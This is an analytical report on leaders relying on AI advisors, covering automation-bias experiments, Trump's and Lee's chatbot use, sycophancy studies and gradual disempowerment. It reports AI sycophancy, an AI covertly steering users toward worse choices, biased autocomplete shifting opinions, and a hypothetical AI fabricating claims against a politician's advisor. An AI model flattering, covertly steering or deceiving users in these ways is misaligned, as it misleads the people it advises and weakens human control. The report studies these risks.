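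*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right. With it, they got 71% right when it gave correct answers and 31% when it gave wrong ones. Participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers over 90% of the time and wrong ones about 80%. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it was wrong.

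Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts an AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool to help with one's own reasoning. In this report's terms, someone who surrenders defers whether or not there is a record to justify it.

Surrender can still improve accuracy. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, and participants behave as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be 71p + 31(1 − p) per cent. That exceeds the 46% they scored on their own whenever p is above 37.5%. So even a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could have helped these participants, because they did badly on their own and didn't always consult it. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that "turning off thought can be a good thing" in many cases, though not in medicine or education. But a leader can't tell from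 a single answer whether surrender will help her.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. People who enjoy thinking hard or who did well on tests of solving unfamiliar problems were more likely to reject them. In a second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy, and people still relied heavily on the chatbot. In a third, half of the participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% among the other participants. Because the same people received both pay and feedback, it's unclear which one helped.

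### What tips people one way or the other

These experiments produced very different rates of agreement with an AI.

| Participants | When they heard from the AI | How often they went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets given wrong advice | After answering | About 8% |
| Civilians given wrong advice | After answering | About 18% |
| Puzzle-solvers who consulted the chatbot and got wrong answers | When they chose to ask | About 80% |
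| All the analysts | Usually before taking a position | 86% (50% by chance) |
| Analysts who had stated the opposite preference | After taking a position | 60% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and people who chose to consult the chatbot were probably unsure of the answer. But the first two rows also clearly differ from the next two in when people got the advice. A person who already has an answer can compare it with the advice and notice a conflict. Without one, she has only the AI's answer to start from and may adjust it without considering others. Timing can't fully explain the difference, because the analysts in the last row had taken a position first and most of them still deferred to the advice. Neither of their options was wrong, so comparing the two would not have revealed a mistake.

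Having an answer already can also make a person too stubborn. The radiologists read the X-rays themselves and gave the AI too little weight. A leader who has defended an answer in public is likely to be even more stubborn, since changing her mind would be embarrassing. None of the participants in these experiments had defended an answer in public. Alexander, who rejected two AI forecasts about a treaty his movement had worked for, is closer to a leader's position.

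#### Mistakes that people can see

Dietvorst and his colleagues found that seeing an algorithm make a mistake can destroy people's trust in it. People can also trust an algorithm too much when they rarely see it make mistakes. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed earlier research in 2016 and found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

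Someone who asks an AI ten questions has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer if the AI is wrong one time in five, but less than a 10% chance if it is wrong one time in a hundred. With the more accurate AI, she may stop checking and miss the rare mistake, but she can still be better off. Suppose she catches half of the mistakes made by an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, and none of those made by an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the first AI leaves her with ten mistakes and the second with two. Automation bias can account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes even as the total falls. The better AI is more dangerous only if its rare mistakes do much more harm, for example because they come in the unfamiliar crises where she most needs help.

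Leaders also see mistakes in some kinds of advice much sooner than in others. An AI that forecasts next week's vote in parliament will soon be wrong in public, while one that recommends a ten-year policy towards a rival power may never be clearly wrong. Leaders who use an AI for long-term policy will therefore have little reason to lose trust in it or to check it.

#### Two kinds of expertise

Experts can check an AI's work if they make the effort. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that an American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, which meant they finished less.

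Expertise made less difference in the Anthropic trial. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts, and neither did their self-rated expertise or trust in AI. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Expertise may also help less when both options are defensible, because there is no mistake for an expert to find.

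Experts can be worse than novices at recognising what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued a property after seeing an asking price that the researchers had altered. The price swayed both groups equally, but the agents mostly denied its influence while the students admitted it. The magazine also reports on 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer's help. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers with that help.

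Logg and her colleagues found that professional forecasters, many of whom worked on national security, gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Pride may explain some of this, but the forecasters were also used to trusting their own methods.

People's response to AI advice also varies with their knowledge of AI, which is separate from their knowledge of the subject. In their original study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those who knew a lot were less so. The West Point cadets fit this pattern. They knew more about AI than the civilians and were both more excited by it and more worried about its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans,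 while the civilians agreed. A head of government who has used a chatbot for a few months may be in the group most prone to automation bias.

#### Accountability and stakes

People make fewer automation-bias errors when they know they will have to answer for their accuracy. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in 2000, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Leaders also answer for their decisions, but usually to voters and colleagues who see only the result, often years later. Those voters and colleagues also reward loyalty and confidence. Someone who expects to defend a decision in public may spend more time preparing the defence than checking the advice.

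High stakes give people a reason to check advice, but they may also bring stress and haste. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. They already believed they were under attack. Shaw and Nave's participants had only 20 cents a puzzle at stake, and they kept relying on the chatbot under time pressure. Stakes may therefore matter less than what people already believe. Under pressure, people may stick to a firm belief if they have one and otherwise accept whatever answer is available.

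### From laboratories to heads of government

Nobody has run an experiment on how heads of government respond to AI advice. The closest substitutes are the professionals who made national security forecasts and the cadets, who are in their early twenties and decades away from high command. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on mid-career and late-career officers.

The experiments that compare AI with human advice also leave out trust in a particular advisor, which seems to matter most to leaders. The cadets' human advisor was an anonymous analyst. A president is more likely to compare an AI with a chief of staff who has worked for her for ten years and knows her allies and her fears. In the historical cases, leaders' trust in the messenger was a fairly good guide to whether they followed an estimate. The finding that people treat AI and human advice alike may therefore hold only for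 advice from strangers. Power could also make leaders less receptive to any advisor, though the evidence for that is modest.

Some results probably do carry over to leaders, who are as short of time as laboratory volunteers and decide many questions on which they have no opinion. A president who asks an AI first about a minor trade dispute or an unfamiliar country is in much the same position as the analysts were. She is even less able to examine the method, and she may not notice if it favours one side. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which most people called an AI helpful even though it was secretly steering them towards worse choices.

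The experiments provide much less evidence about how she would treat AI advice on subjects she has campaigned on. A preference stated privately to a chatbot is a poor proxy for a public promise, and the Danish councillors misread even simple figures that went against their politics. She seems more likely to treat an unwelcome AI forecast as she treats an unwelcome intelligence estimate. She could point to a mistake the AI had made, since it will usually have made at least one.

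The Anthropic trial applies more directly to a president's staff. Like the trial's 50 analysts, they use data to make recommendations for someone else. A president might refuse to consult an AI and still receive a briefing in which an AI agent had made most of the judgment calls. The briefing would carry a human analyst's name and give reasons in his own words, and he might sincerely tell her that the conclusion was his. Her distrust of AI wouldn't protect her, because she wouldn't know that an AI had shaped the briefing.

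Researchers could test politicians more directly by asking mayors or members of parliament for a first estimate and then giving them all the same forecast. They would tell half of them that it came from an AI and half that it came from government analysts. The Brazilian and Danish experiments show that hundreds of politicians will take part in such studies. Heads of government are too few, since the world has fewer than 200 and researchers would need about 180 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Logg's two groups.

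## How do leaders use AI advice now, and can they make it agree with them?

Researchers can't run experiments on heads of government, but a few leaders have said publicly that they consult AI, and officials have described what one of them asked it. In each case, the AI may have changed the leader's decision, confirmed one he had nearly made, or helped him defend one in public.

### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

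The best-known case relies on accounts from unnamed officials. In December 2025, Elon Musk visited Donald Trump in the Oval Office, and Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said carried drugs. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Time magazine's account that Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said that Grok's answer described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular, and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

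Trump has confirmed little about how he uses AI. When reporters asked him in September 2026, he said, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but wouldn't explain how (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

The Korea Times notes in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. Trump was already attacking boats, and by this account he asked how people would react, not whether to go ahead. Grok's answer may have removed any doubt he still had, but nobody outside the room can know whether he had any.

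Grok's answer was right, but the question was easy. Anyone who followed Venezuelan politics knew that Maduro was unpopular, and "many" would have been correct even if only a third of the country had celebrated. It was harder to predict whether his army would fight and who would govern afterwards. The answer also suited Trump, and we can't tell whether Grok was being accurate or agreeable without knowing how it would have answered a president who opposed the operation. If Trump did conclude that Grok was ingenious, he based that on one easy forecast, not a track record.

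#### The demand for the records

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump arguing that he must keep every chatbot prompt that he or his staff submitted while carrying out official duties, along with the answers (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). Under American law, the public owns material that a president or his staff create or receive in the course of those duties. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, reports that the two Democrats also asked for a briefing by 11 November. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires.

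Raskin and Garcia object that Trump consulted Grok, but not Congress, about Venezuela, that chatbots are insecure, and that their owners can manipulate them. They note that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. But those interests would have given Musk a reason to discourage the operation, so his interests can't explain an encouraging answer.

They also cite a CNN story, based on unnamed sources, in which AI came much closer to changing a decision. Earlier in 2026, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The chatbot's error could therefore bring commanders close to a confrontation with China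 without any of them consulting or trusting an AI.

### President Lee asks Gemini

The best documented case comes from South Korea, where President Lee Jae Myung published the AI's answer himself. On 2 October 2026 the country replaced its prosecutors' office with two agencies, one to investigate serious crimes and one to prosecute them. Lee wanted the heads of both to attend cabinet meetings. Critics objected that the agencies might one day have to investigate Lee or his ministers. 凤凰网, citing the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, reports that no prosecutor general had attended a cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000.

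The new investigations chief attended on 20 October. The next day Lee posted an answer from Gemini, Google's AI assistant, under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, the law puts both agencies under the president's authority, and the opposing view is sophistry.

*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and got a warning that it could. Another member of parliament reported getting the answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The leader of the main opposition party asked about Lee's own corruption trials, which have been on hold since he took office, and reported getting the answer that they should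 of course resume.

Gemini's answers about the cabinet contradict each other less than the politicians implied. Lee asked about the law and Kim asked about public trust, each choosing the question that would help him. Gemini could have answered both correctly, because a president can have the legal power to summon a prosecutor to cabinet and still damage public trust by doing it.

Gemini didn't change Lee's decision. He had been calling for such officials to attend since January. The day after his post, he said he already had the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were defying basic logic. By his own account, then, he used it to justify his decision publicly. He had also told the head of Google's AI laboratory in April that Gemini sometimes missed the point.

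Gemini's endorsement worked badly as a justification, because President Lee's opponents could get one just as easily. He was also accused of governing by chatbot. 김 (2026), in *이기인 "'제미나이가 그러던데요?'⋯李 폰 좀 압수해라*, quotes an opposition leader, Lee Ki-in, who asked whether the president had so few aides willing to criticise him that he had only a chat window left. That was a partisan jibe, but a leader who finds an AI more pleasant than her staff might well start asking her staff less.

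### A second opinion, a cabinet seat and a co-worker

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he gave them no sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson mentioned no decision that a chatbot had changed, and leaders tend to describe their own habits favorably. Still, he described asking for the case against his own view, which is nearly the opposite of what Lee did.

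In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would analyse decisions as ministers made them and offer technical advice. An AI that reports to the whole cabinet could show every minister an unwelcome forecast at once, which makes it harder for any one of them to suppress. However, the government also controls the system, and the announcement doesn't show whether ministers listen to it.

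At the CIA, AI mostly helps the people who write for leaders. Michael Ellis, the deputy director, expects it to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, drafting reports and testing conclusions, according to The Cipher Brief. The agency already has a system, OSIRIS, that summarises public information and answers analysts' questions. The Cipher Brief also reports, in a discussion of satellite images and video, that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Ellis says analysts are still working out how to check and cite what an AI contributes. Until they do, a president may not know which judgments in a report were made by a person.

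| Case | Evidence | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Grok | Unnamed officials | Confirmed his view, at most |
| The Chinese ship | Unnamed sources | Nearly changed a military decision |
| Lee and Gemini | His own posts and statements | Served as public justification |
| Kristersson and ChatGPT | His own description | Gave a second opinion, with unknown effect |
| The UAE cabinet | Official announcement | Unknown |
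| CIA analysts | An official's statements | Helps with reports, with unknown effect on leaders |

None of these leaders is known to have dropped a plan because an AI advised against it, but we probably wouldn't hear of it if one had. A president who publishes a chatbot's answer will pick one that supports him, and he has every reason to keep quiet about one that changed his mind. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* draws on public registers of AI projects in the governments it studied, but those registers won't show what a minister asks a chatbot on her phone.

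### What an AI advisor gets past

The minister who promised parliament that sanctions would work by spring had five filters between her and good advice, from her choice of advisor to her use of the answer. AI advice gets through some of these more easily than an analyst's does. Most of the Brazilian mayors invited to hear about tax research never came, but the minister can consult a chatbot at midnight without scheduling a meeting. It can also cut ten pages to three lines and explain the same point five times if she needs it to.

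An AI advisor also has no career to protect. Before Tulsi Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins from the National Intelligence Council, her chief of staff pressed him to "rethink" the council's finding on Venezuela, and he refused, according to Lawfare. An AI can't lose a career this way, though someone can replace it with another model.

Privacy is a less certain advantage. If Raskin and Garcia are right about the law, an American president's conversations with a chatbot are records that opponents may eventually read. A president who expects that may ask only questions that would look good if published. If the conversations are not kept, she can ask freely, but she can also hide that she ignored an AI's warning.

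The leader controls the remaining filters, because she still writes the question, judges the answer and decides what to do with it. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues that AI can't overcome closed minds. His examples are Israel's intelligence chief in 1973 and Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. He is probably right about a leader who has stopped looking for reasons to change course. Easy access to an AI should help more with a leader who is still unsure, or who has never had time to look.

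### An advisor that tends to agree

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured it in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some test cases came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum's readers had judged against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

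Cheng and colleagues also had people discuss quarrels with either a sycophantic AI or a more neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in, and a leader choosing between two systems may prefer the one that gives worse advice.

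Other studies test whether a model gives way when a user objects. In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models gave way in 58% of cases. About three-quarters of those changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. *BrokenMath*, also from 2025, altered mathematical theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

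These models are all more than a year old, and none of the tests involved a minister asking about sanctions. Her situation is probably closer to a quarrel with a friend than to a theorem, since she has taken a side and wants to hear that she was right. If she asks how to tighten the sanctions so that they work by spring, she also unintentionally reveals which answer she hopes for.

### Asking again, or asking another model

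A minister who keeps asking an AI about her plan until it agrees can make its endorsement almost worthless as evidence. Suppose half of her plans are good, and the AI endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. If she asks once and it endorses her plan, the chance that the plan is good rises from 50% to 75%. But suppose she asks up to ten times, in fresh conversations that give independent answers, and shows the cabinet the first endorsement she gets. Nearly every plan, good or bad, will then get an endorsement, so the chance that an endorsed plan is good is only about 51%.

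Her colleagues see the same transcript whether she asked once or many times, so they can't tell how much weight to give it unless they know how often she asked. She may also mislead herself, because she can always discard an answer with the reasonable excuse that she worded the question badly.

A leader may also find a model that agrees with them from the start. In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, versions of Llama, Gemini and Qwen tended to choose escalation in international crises, while versions of Claude, GPT and Mistral tended to choose less conflict. Companies have since replaced most of those models, so the ranking is out of date, but a leader who wanted support for a strike could still look for the most hawkish system available. All eight models tested also recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia,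 so a British minister who consulted all eight could have found them all leaning the same way.

Brenner expects the AI systems within a government to compete and seldom agree. In that case each faction in a cabinet could present its own AI's forecast, much as rival agencies present their own estimates now. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, says that when an answer isn't easy to find she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. She would treat disagreement among them as a reason for doubt, whereas a minister looking for support would also try several models but keep the answer she liked.

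Leaders may choose an AI model through a personal connection rather than for its answers, as they often do with human advisors. If Time's account is right, Trump consulted Grok while its owner was visiting, so he may have started using it because of that connection.

### Pressure on the advisor's maker

A leader with power over an AI company can press it to change its model instead of searching for one that agrees with her. Intelligence chiefs can resist or soften pressure from above before it affects an estimate, but a company can change all of a model's later answers at once. Raskin and Garcia recall that Musk had Grok changed in 2025 because he thought it too "politically correct". That July the altered chatbot praised Hitler. Musk presumably didn't want that result, so an owner can evidently change a model's politics quickly but can't control the change precisely.

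#### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a company breaks the terms and the agency ends the contract, the company may have to pay for removing its system. The order applies only to models the government buys.

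The order's supporters have a reasonable case. Google's image generator had drawn the American founders and popes with the wrong race or sex, and taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for a system whose maker has built its own politics into the answers. If the order convinced officials that a model was neutral, they might also accept more of its unwelcome answers. A company can comply with much of the order by disclosing the instructions it gives the model, without changing any answers.

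The first objection to the order is that the administration decides what counts as neutral. The order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideological dogma but names no equivalent belief on the right. A company that wants to keep its contracts has to guess what else the administration would call biased, and the safest guess is any claim the president has recently denied. The company could then change a forecast about Iran without being asked, which would be indirect politicization. So far, though, the incentive is much clearer than any effect on what AI systems tell officials.

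#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fight over Anthropic began over military use of its model, Claude. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a company's business with the government and its contractors.

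The government argued that a company able to influence its models after selling them is a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted this argument two to one in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The argument is somewhat persuasive for advice as well as weapons. If a supplier can change the model a president consults, it can change the advice she gets in a crisis, and she might not notice.

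Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out and asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A federal court in California agreed with Anthropic about a parallel designation under a different law. The Fulcrum quotes Judge Rita Lin, who called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" because Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon's position in the press.

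Nobody asked Anthropic to change an assessment, so this isn't politicization in the usual sense. But other AI companies have now seen what can happen to a supplier that refuses the government something it wants. The government can also apply pressure without a legal basis. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without any specific authority to block it. The White House's leverage was Anthropic's fear of making a bad relationship worse.

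A government could avoid depending on companies by building its own AI. Another Lawfare essay predicts that presidents will come to use a dedicated "Presidential Model", because otherwise their subordinates and the heads of companies would have better analysis than they do. A government-built model would remove the commercial reasons for flattery and the risk that a supplier tampers with the advice. But its builders would work for the president, as the CIA's analysts do, and she could pressure them in the same way.

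### Does AI hand leaders back their own assumptions?

Keren Yarhi-Milo, who showed that leaders rely on vivid personal impressions when they judge an adversary, thinks AI could make this worse. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), she warns of AI "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

How much authority a leader gives an AI matters as much as whether it agrees with her. Suppose a president who began with no view now thinks there is a 70% chance that an enemy will back down, mainly because of how its leader behaved at a summit. She describes the summit to an AI, which picks up her view and also answers 70%. If she treats this as a second, independent judgment, the odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, and she should now be about 84% sure, even though she has learned nothing new. A flattering aide could have the same effect,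 but she knows that he wants a promotion and can discount what he says. An AI has no obvious motive, so she may not discount its answer. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) raises a similar concern about "human-AI echo chambers".

Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier blames overconfident and obsequious AI answers on corporate decisions and says they aren't inherent in the technology. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, since companies make those decisions partly because users like agreeable answers, and a president is an important user.

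AI often changes people's minds. In Schwardmann's experiment, even a flattering AI moved people away from their initial leanings on average. In the Anthropic trial, most analysts who had taken a position abandoned it when the agent disagreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues also found signs that the agent's view pulled some recommendations away from the analysts' own estimates of the benefit, though that result could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, the risk that AI will steer leaders is greater than the risk that it will simply agree with them.

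However, the trial shows only that experts will give way to an AI that argues with them, and the chatbot on a president's phone may not argue with her. Yarhi-Milo's warning fits best when a leader already has a firm belief, describes the situation in her own terms and uses a system that tends to agree, as she probably would on a war she has promised to win. On a trade dispute she has never thought about, she has few assumptions for the AI to repeat, and she could easily adopt its leanings.

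We also have to compare AI advice with the advice a leader would get otherwise. Before the war with Iran, Trump already had Hegseth and Caine to reassure him, so an AI that agreed with him would have added little. An AI that brought up the Strait of Hormuz would have given him another warning to set aside.

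## How could reliance on AI advisors reduce human control?

A president could lose control to an AI advisor on the many questions where she has no firm view and its advice looks sensible. This is less likely when she sets its warning aside, because she has still made the decision herself. Control can shift this way without anyone seizing power, and each step can look like good management.

### From drafting to deciding

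Imagine a minister whose office starts using an AI advisor in a border dispute. At first the AI only drafts the options. She could respond in perhaps twenty ways, and it gives her three, each with a page of reasons. She is free to choose among the three, but if the AI's selection is unrelated to her preferences, there is only a 15% chance that it includes the option she would have liked best. Human officials also narrow the list, but she can ask them what they left out and why.

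Officials who draft with an AI may also come to share its opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people, some of whom wrote about issues such as the death penalty using a biased AI autocomplete. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias didn't prevent this. The research was published in Science Advances (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

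Next, the minister's staff check the three options. They are busy, so they ask an AI, often the same one, whether the draft has missed anything. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the world's leading AI models would soon be on every network in his department (Rushing, 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*). When a few models serve a whole department, a second reading will tend to miss whatever the first one missed.

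Competition then discourages the minister from disagreeing with the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions. A rival minister follows every recommendation, while she overrules one in five and is right in only 30% of those cases. His decisions are right 90% of the time and hers 82%, and he decides faster. A prime minister who promotes people for results will promote him. She could beat him only by working out which recommendations were wrong, and that gets harder as the AI improves.

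Meanwhile the minister's staff get less practice at preparing plans themselves. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, lists human autonomy among the things AI may put at risk, and cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. Doctors may lose skills this way too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had started using AI in colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards, though other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop. If officials lose skills in the same way, the minister will eventually have nobody who can prepare a plan without the AI.

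By then the minister still has formal authority, since she signs every decision and could refuse to, but she has lost most of her real authority. No one could tell this from her record, because a minister in full control with an excellent advisor would also sign 99 recommendations out of 100.

Nobody has documented a government going through this whole sequence. The evidence is strongest for the early steps, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly adopted the agent's choices and then explained them as their own. The competitive step rests mainly on an argument about incentives.

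### Why five memos may be one opinion

A careful leader might protect herself by asking several ministries for separate advice. This works only if they make different mistakes.

Take the besieged city again, and say that five ministries each estimate how long it can hold out. Each typically misses by 10 weeks. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the five will typically miss by only 4.5 weeks, because some guess too high and others too low. If all five ministries used the same AI, they will tend to miss in the same direction, and averaging won't correct that. For n equally accurate advisors whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, the average is as good as the average of

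n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisors. With five advisors and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Five memos are worth | Typical error of their average | A hundred memos are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 weeks | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 weeks | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 7.7 weeks | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.2 weeks | 1.2 |

Asking for more memos hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.8, no number of advisors can be worth more than 1.25 independent ones.

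The greater danger is that the leader becomes too confident. Suppose each memo contains only a yes-or-no forecast of whether the city will fall this year, and each forecast is right 80% of the time. If she has no view of her own and five independent forecasts are all yes, she should be 99.9% sure the city will fall, but only 80% sure if all five repeat one AI's answer. The memos look the same in both cases, with five different letterheads and five human signatures.

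The 0.8 figure is only an illustration, and the real correlation will vary by question and by model. Human advisors share mistakes too, as the intelligence services of several countries did over Iraq's weapons. But those services were separate organisations that could have disagreed, whereas the same AI model can advise a ministry, the think tank that criticises it and the journalist who reports on both.

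Rushing imagines a busy politician whose AI tells him that a longtime advisor is secretly undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed something odd, a think tank has published graphs of the advisor's mistakes, and constituents are writing to complain. All six sources that confirm the claim in the story trace back to the same AI.

A reader of Rushing's essay added a case from Britain. When police in the West Midlands kept fans of an Israeli football team away from a match, they relied on evidence of an earlier visit by the team to Britain that an AI had made up. The police chief apologised in January 2026 and then stepped down. People outside the police could catch this error because they could check whether the earlier match had taken place. If the AI had only exaggerated how dangerous the fans were, the error would have been much harder for them to catch.

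### States that no longer need their citizens

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from one minister's office to a whole society. In the paper, *gradual disempowerment* means that people lose influence through many small handovers to AI, without any seizure of power.

One argument is that governments have reason to serve their citizens because they need people to pay taxes, fight in the army and staff government offices. People can refuse to do these things, which gives even a harsh ruler some reason to keep them content. If AI did most of this work, and most tax revenue came from companies that run AI, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but officials would have less reason to fear strikes or mass resignations.

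Kulveit and his co-authors expect similar changes in the economy, where AI replaces workers and then managers, and in culture, where it produces more of what people read and watch. They think these changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing people could press for laws that made replacement easier, while AI-written articles persuaded voters that this was progress. They think making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough, because the designers face the same pressure to compete. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

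Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They would still vote, but a legislator who relied on an AI to explain the bill, the objections to it and existing law would have little else to contribute.

### Would leaders let themselves lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence this way, but doubts that the most powerful people would. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and they want to keep their power. If their AI systems are *aligned*, meaning that they reliably do what their users want, these people can ask whether their current course will make them lose control and get a truthful answer. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite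 aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. If an aligned AI is wiser and better motivated than a minister, keeping the minister in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. He thinks people could see the process developing and respond to it, because it is gradual.

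In his reply, Kulveit doubted that formal power would keep producing real power. He pointed out that British monarchs once had a large say in setting and spending taxes and now have almost none, though officials still collect taxes in the king's name. The king must still approve every law, but no British monarch has refused to since 1708.

Another reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and after the French Revolution the remaining kings could see what resistance might lead to. This weakens the comparison as an account of how power changes hands, since it suggests a handover to AI would also meet resistance. It doesn't affect Kulveit's narrower point that people can keep a title and go on signing documents long after someone else has started making the decisions.

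Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the people in office may end up approving whatever the institution's systems propose. If it serves the president personally, she gains the powers of a dictator, which officials and citizens would have reason to fight. Davidson asked why an AI would be loyal to the state rather than to the people running it, and why they wouldn't notice and change its goals. Such loyalty could plausibly arise without anyone choosing it. A ministry might train its AI on its own rules and past decisions, and each new minister would inherit a system that defended the ministry's habits better than any civil servant could.

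Another of the paper's authors gave Davidson a different reply. If truthful AI advisors would save leaders from disaster, why do leaders now so often appoint bad advisors and listen to them? Johnson and Trump both went ahead despite accurate warnings.

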